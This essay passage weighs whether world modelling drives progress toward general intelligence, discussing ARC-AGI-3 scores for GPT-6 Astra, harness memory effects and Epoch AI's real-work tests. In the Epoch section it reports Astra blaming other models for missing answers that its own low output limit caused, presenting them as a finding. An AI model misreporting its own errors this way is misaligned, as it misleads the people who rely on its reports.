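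When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it went further. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another of its programs compared predictions with what actually happened. Researchers usually have to infer a world model from a network's activity or choices, but here Astra had written one down and was correcting it. (The people in ARC Prize's tests had neither code nor a notepad, so the scores from this version aren't a fair comparison with theirs.)

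ARC Prize found that leading models generally make no progress in games they don't understand, but play about as efficiently as people in games they do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

The score is based on the number of actions, so it leaves out the money spent. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The score also leaves out experience before the test, which Chollet's formula would include. A laboratory could train a model on huge numbers of practice games, as ARC Prize believes happened with the earlier puzzles. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's result, and the scored games are supposed to be unlike any that came before, but the human testers certainly had less practice than Astra at tasks other than the scored games.

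### Memory and the harness

The two harnesses gave Astra very different scores, particularly when the model did little reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The dispute over which score to believe began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was largely due to forgetting. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at most, and a player can easily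 need more moves than that.

OpenAI changed two settings. The model kept its reasoning, and the system summarised the record when it grew too long (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It defends the standard harness as a way to compare different companies' models under identical conditions. That harness provides everything a player needs to solve the games but leaves the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. OpenAI replies that nobody uses its models that way. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% but omits the lower figure from its summary of the results.

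The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking and didn't have to rely on notes. The lower score is also useful because it measures how well a model can choose what it will need later. People can also read the notes used in that test, whereas the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

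OpenAI's settings are the same for every game and, unlike the forecasts in Yang's loan prompts, add no information about the answer. Astra had to infer how each maze or paint container worked, so the gap does not mean that the harness supplied the intelligence. But the model scored 99.9% with its memory, and the same weights scored at most 62.7% without it, so a statement about how intelligent "GPT-6 Astra" is makes little sense unless it specifies whether that memory is included.

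The results with reasoning switched off are hard to explain if the benefit came only from saving the model's thoughts, because without reasoning there should be few thoughts to save. A large part of the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of what happened in the game. The taxi network had a similar problem keeping track of its position.

### Astra at work

Astra scored so high on ARC-AGI-3 that later models have almost no room to improve. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, therefore needs a different kind of test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for the hardest professional projects.

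Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried giving models its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

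In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so they don't take the score to mean that the models are nearly two thirds of the way to automating the work. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

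*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

One of Astra's mistakes in October resembles the failures of the earlier models on ARC-AGI-3. Astra was running an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It noticed the missing answers but reported them as an important finding about what the models could do, when its own setting had caused them.

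Another failure may have had less to do with prediction. Despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Fable might have been unable to predict how a reader would react, but it might also have had a poor idea of what a good chart is for.

Eleven tasks at one small organisation can't represent the economy, and the standard is strict. Managers send back drafts from human employees too, and an employee can usually ask a question first. But models also seem to fall short of OpenAI's definition on larger tests. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI output on paid freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, with a professional's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or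 beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent when the index came out managed 2.5%. That is a large improvement, and Anthropic has since released better models, but 15.8% is far from the "most" in OpenAI's definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's economic standard, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

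ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI either. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Epoch's tasks have none of these features.

### Whether general competence requires world modelling

People who call better world modelling progress toward general intelligence may mean that general intelligence requires it, that the two increase together, or that a good enough world model would be all a system needs. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

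The case that generality requires world modelling is fairly strong. The 2025 theorem supports it, though nobody has shown that any real agent meets the theorem's conditions. ARC-AGI-3 adds evidence from real systems. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had broad knowledge and could do many tasks, yet they made almost no progress in new games whose rules they misunderstood. Opus won one easy level of ka59 with a false theory of the game, but that theory failed as soon as the game changed.

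This evidence is partly circular, because ARC Prize designed the games to require modelling and rejected any that random play could complete. The scores therefore show that modelling is necessary in settings like these games, where a player has no examples to copy. Much paid work does provide examples. An office may process the same kinds of invoices in the same way every month, and a system trained on enough of them could do the job without predicting much about the effects of its actions. If "most economically valuable work" consisted of such routines, a system might meet OpenAI's standard with little world modelling, but it would fail ARC Prize's.

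The system would probably soon meet an invoice unlike any it had seen, which is the best reason to expect that a world model is necessary in practice under all four standards. But how often work departs from routine is an empirical question about jobs, which arguments about the nature of intelligence can't settle.

### Whether the two increase together

World modelling and general ability both improved in 2026. The official ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 162 to 166 between the same two models.

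A correlation between world modelling and other abilities across models is weaker evidence than it looks that modelling contributes to generality. New models usually have more computing power and better training, so almost any two abilities will improve together from one model to the next. Children's shoe size and vocabulary also increase together, because both increase with age. To show that modelling contributes to generality, researchers would have to improve a system's modelling, keep everything else the same, and see whether it gets better at other things.

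The harness comparison comes closest to this. Astra's weights were the same in both conditions, and it played far better when it could keep what it had learned about a game. But the comparison only shows an effect on games, and memory could help in ways other than improving the model of the rules, such as keeping track of a plan.

Skill at world modelling is also only loosely linked to performance on other tasks. Astra had the best ARC-AGI-3 score on record in September, but a month later it only tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's work. Skill at modelling one kind of world doesn't even guarantee skill at modelling another. Astra seldom identified the altered law of physics in the simulated rooms, though that test gave it no hint that there was anything to discover. A player in ARC-AGI-3 knows that it is in a game.

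### Whether a good world model is enough

A program that implements the rules of chess is a perfect simulator of the game. It can produce the next position from any position and legal move, but it never chooses a move, and it has no use outside chess. A highly accurate weather simulator is narrow in the same way, so accuracy alone can't make a system general.

The more interesting case is a simulator of everything. Suppose a system could predict the result of any action anywhere. To choose an action *a*, it would still need to compare the outcomes, for example by

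value of *a* = Σ *P*(outcome, given *a*) × *U*(outcome)

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. The world model supplies *P*. It doesn't supply *U*, which says how good each outcome is. The bank and the borrower in the lending example could agree on *P* and still disagree about a loan.

People can usually provide *U* by stating an objective, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to work out what counts as winning. A player who understood every moving part of a game but missed the pattern in the corner could predict the screen perfectly and never finish a level. A defender of world models could say that the winning condition is a fact about the game, so a complete model would include it. That works for games but less well for Epoch's chart, because a designer could know all the ways readers might react to it and still not know which reaction to aim for.

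Memory is another requirement, because knowing how something works isn't always enough to predict what it will do next. Suppose a door opens on every third push. Someone who knows this rule and remembers the last two pushes can say for certain whether the next one will open the door. If they have forgotten those pushes, they can only say that the chance is one in three. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing long-term memories as a separate ability for a similar reason.

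Even with a goal, a perfect model and a good memory, a system must find a plan. If a game offers four useful actions at each turn and takes 40 turns to win, there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible sequences. An ideal agent such as AIXI could work through them all, but a real one needs some way to tell which are worth considering, as Newell and Simon argued about search.

The card game Slay the Spire gives some idea of how much this matters. The game came out nearly ten years ago, so models' training data includes a great deal about its rules. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. In the sequel, released in 2026, Astra won 35% at the hardest setting, while the best players win about 95%. Ignorance of the basic rules can't be the main problem. The models may still mispredict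 some things, such as which cards will work well together much later, but the difference probably has a lot to do with weighing risks over a long series of choices.

World modelling is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence unless "world model" is defined to include goals, memory and planning. The term can be used that way, but calling world modelling sufficient would then mean only that a system with all the parts of general intelligence is generally intelligent.

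### Whether there is one quantity to make progress on

One objection to the phrase "progress toward general intelligence" is that it assumes a single scale of intelligence, and no such scale exists. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index when it came out, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is similarly uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

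Any overall ranking depends on how much each area counts. Kan and colleagues chose their areas, such as chip design and biology, according to where they expect the most advanced models to matter, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A benchmark that weighted industries by size could rank the same models differently. The Legg-Hutter measure has the same problem, since its rankings depend on the language used to set the weights.

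How the scores are combined also matters. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine of Hendrycks's ten abilities and zero on storing memories. Its ordinary average is 90%, which sounds close to general intelligence, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. The ordinary average makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and the geometric mean makes sense if a system is only as capable as its weakest ability allows. A system that can't store memories may be of little use for a job that lasts months, however well it reasons.

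In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, or "Jagged AGI", because its abilities are uneven and it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so it is easier to meet than OpenAI's.

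The objection is right about the single scale, but talk of progress can still be meaningful. Human abilities are also distinct, yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists find an overall score useful. Models' scores on different tests often rise together too. An improvement can be general even if it raises some abilities more than others and leaves some unchanged.

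Better world modelling would count as more progress under some of the four standards than others. It is directly relevant to ARC Prize's standard, since a learner that understands a new situation sooner needs fewer attempts. Under Hendrycks's, it could improve reasoning without raising the score of zero for storing memories. Under OpenAI's, the benefit depends on the job. A better model of cause and effect might have kept Astra from misreading its own failed experiment, but Epoch would still have needed someone who knew which experiment was worth running.
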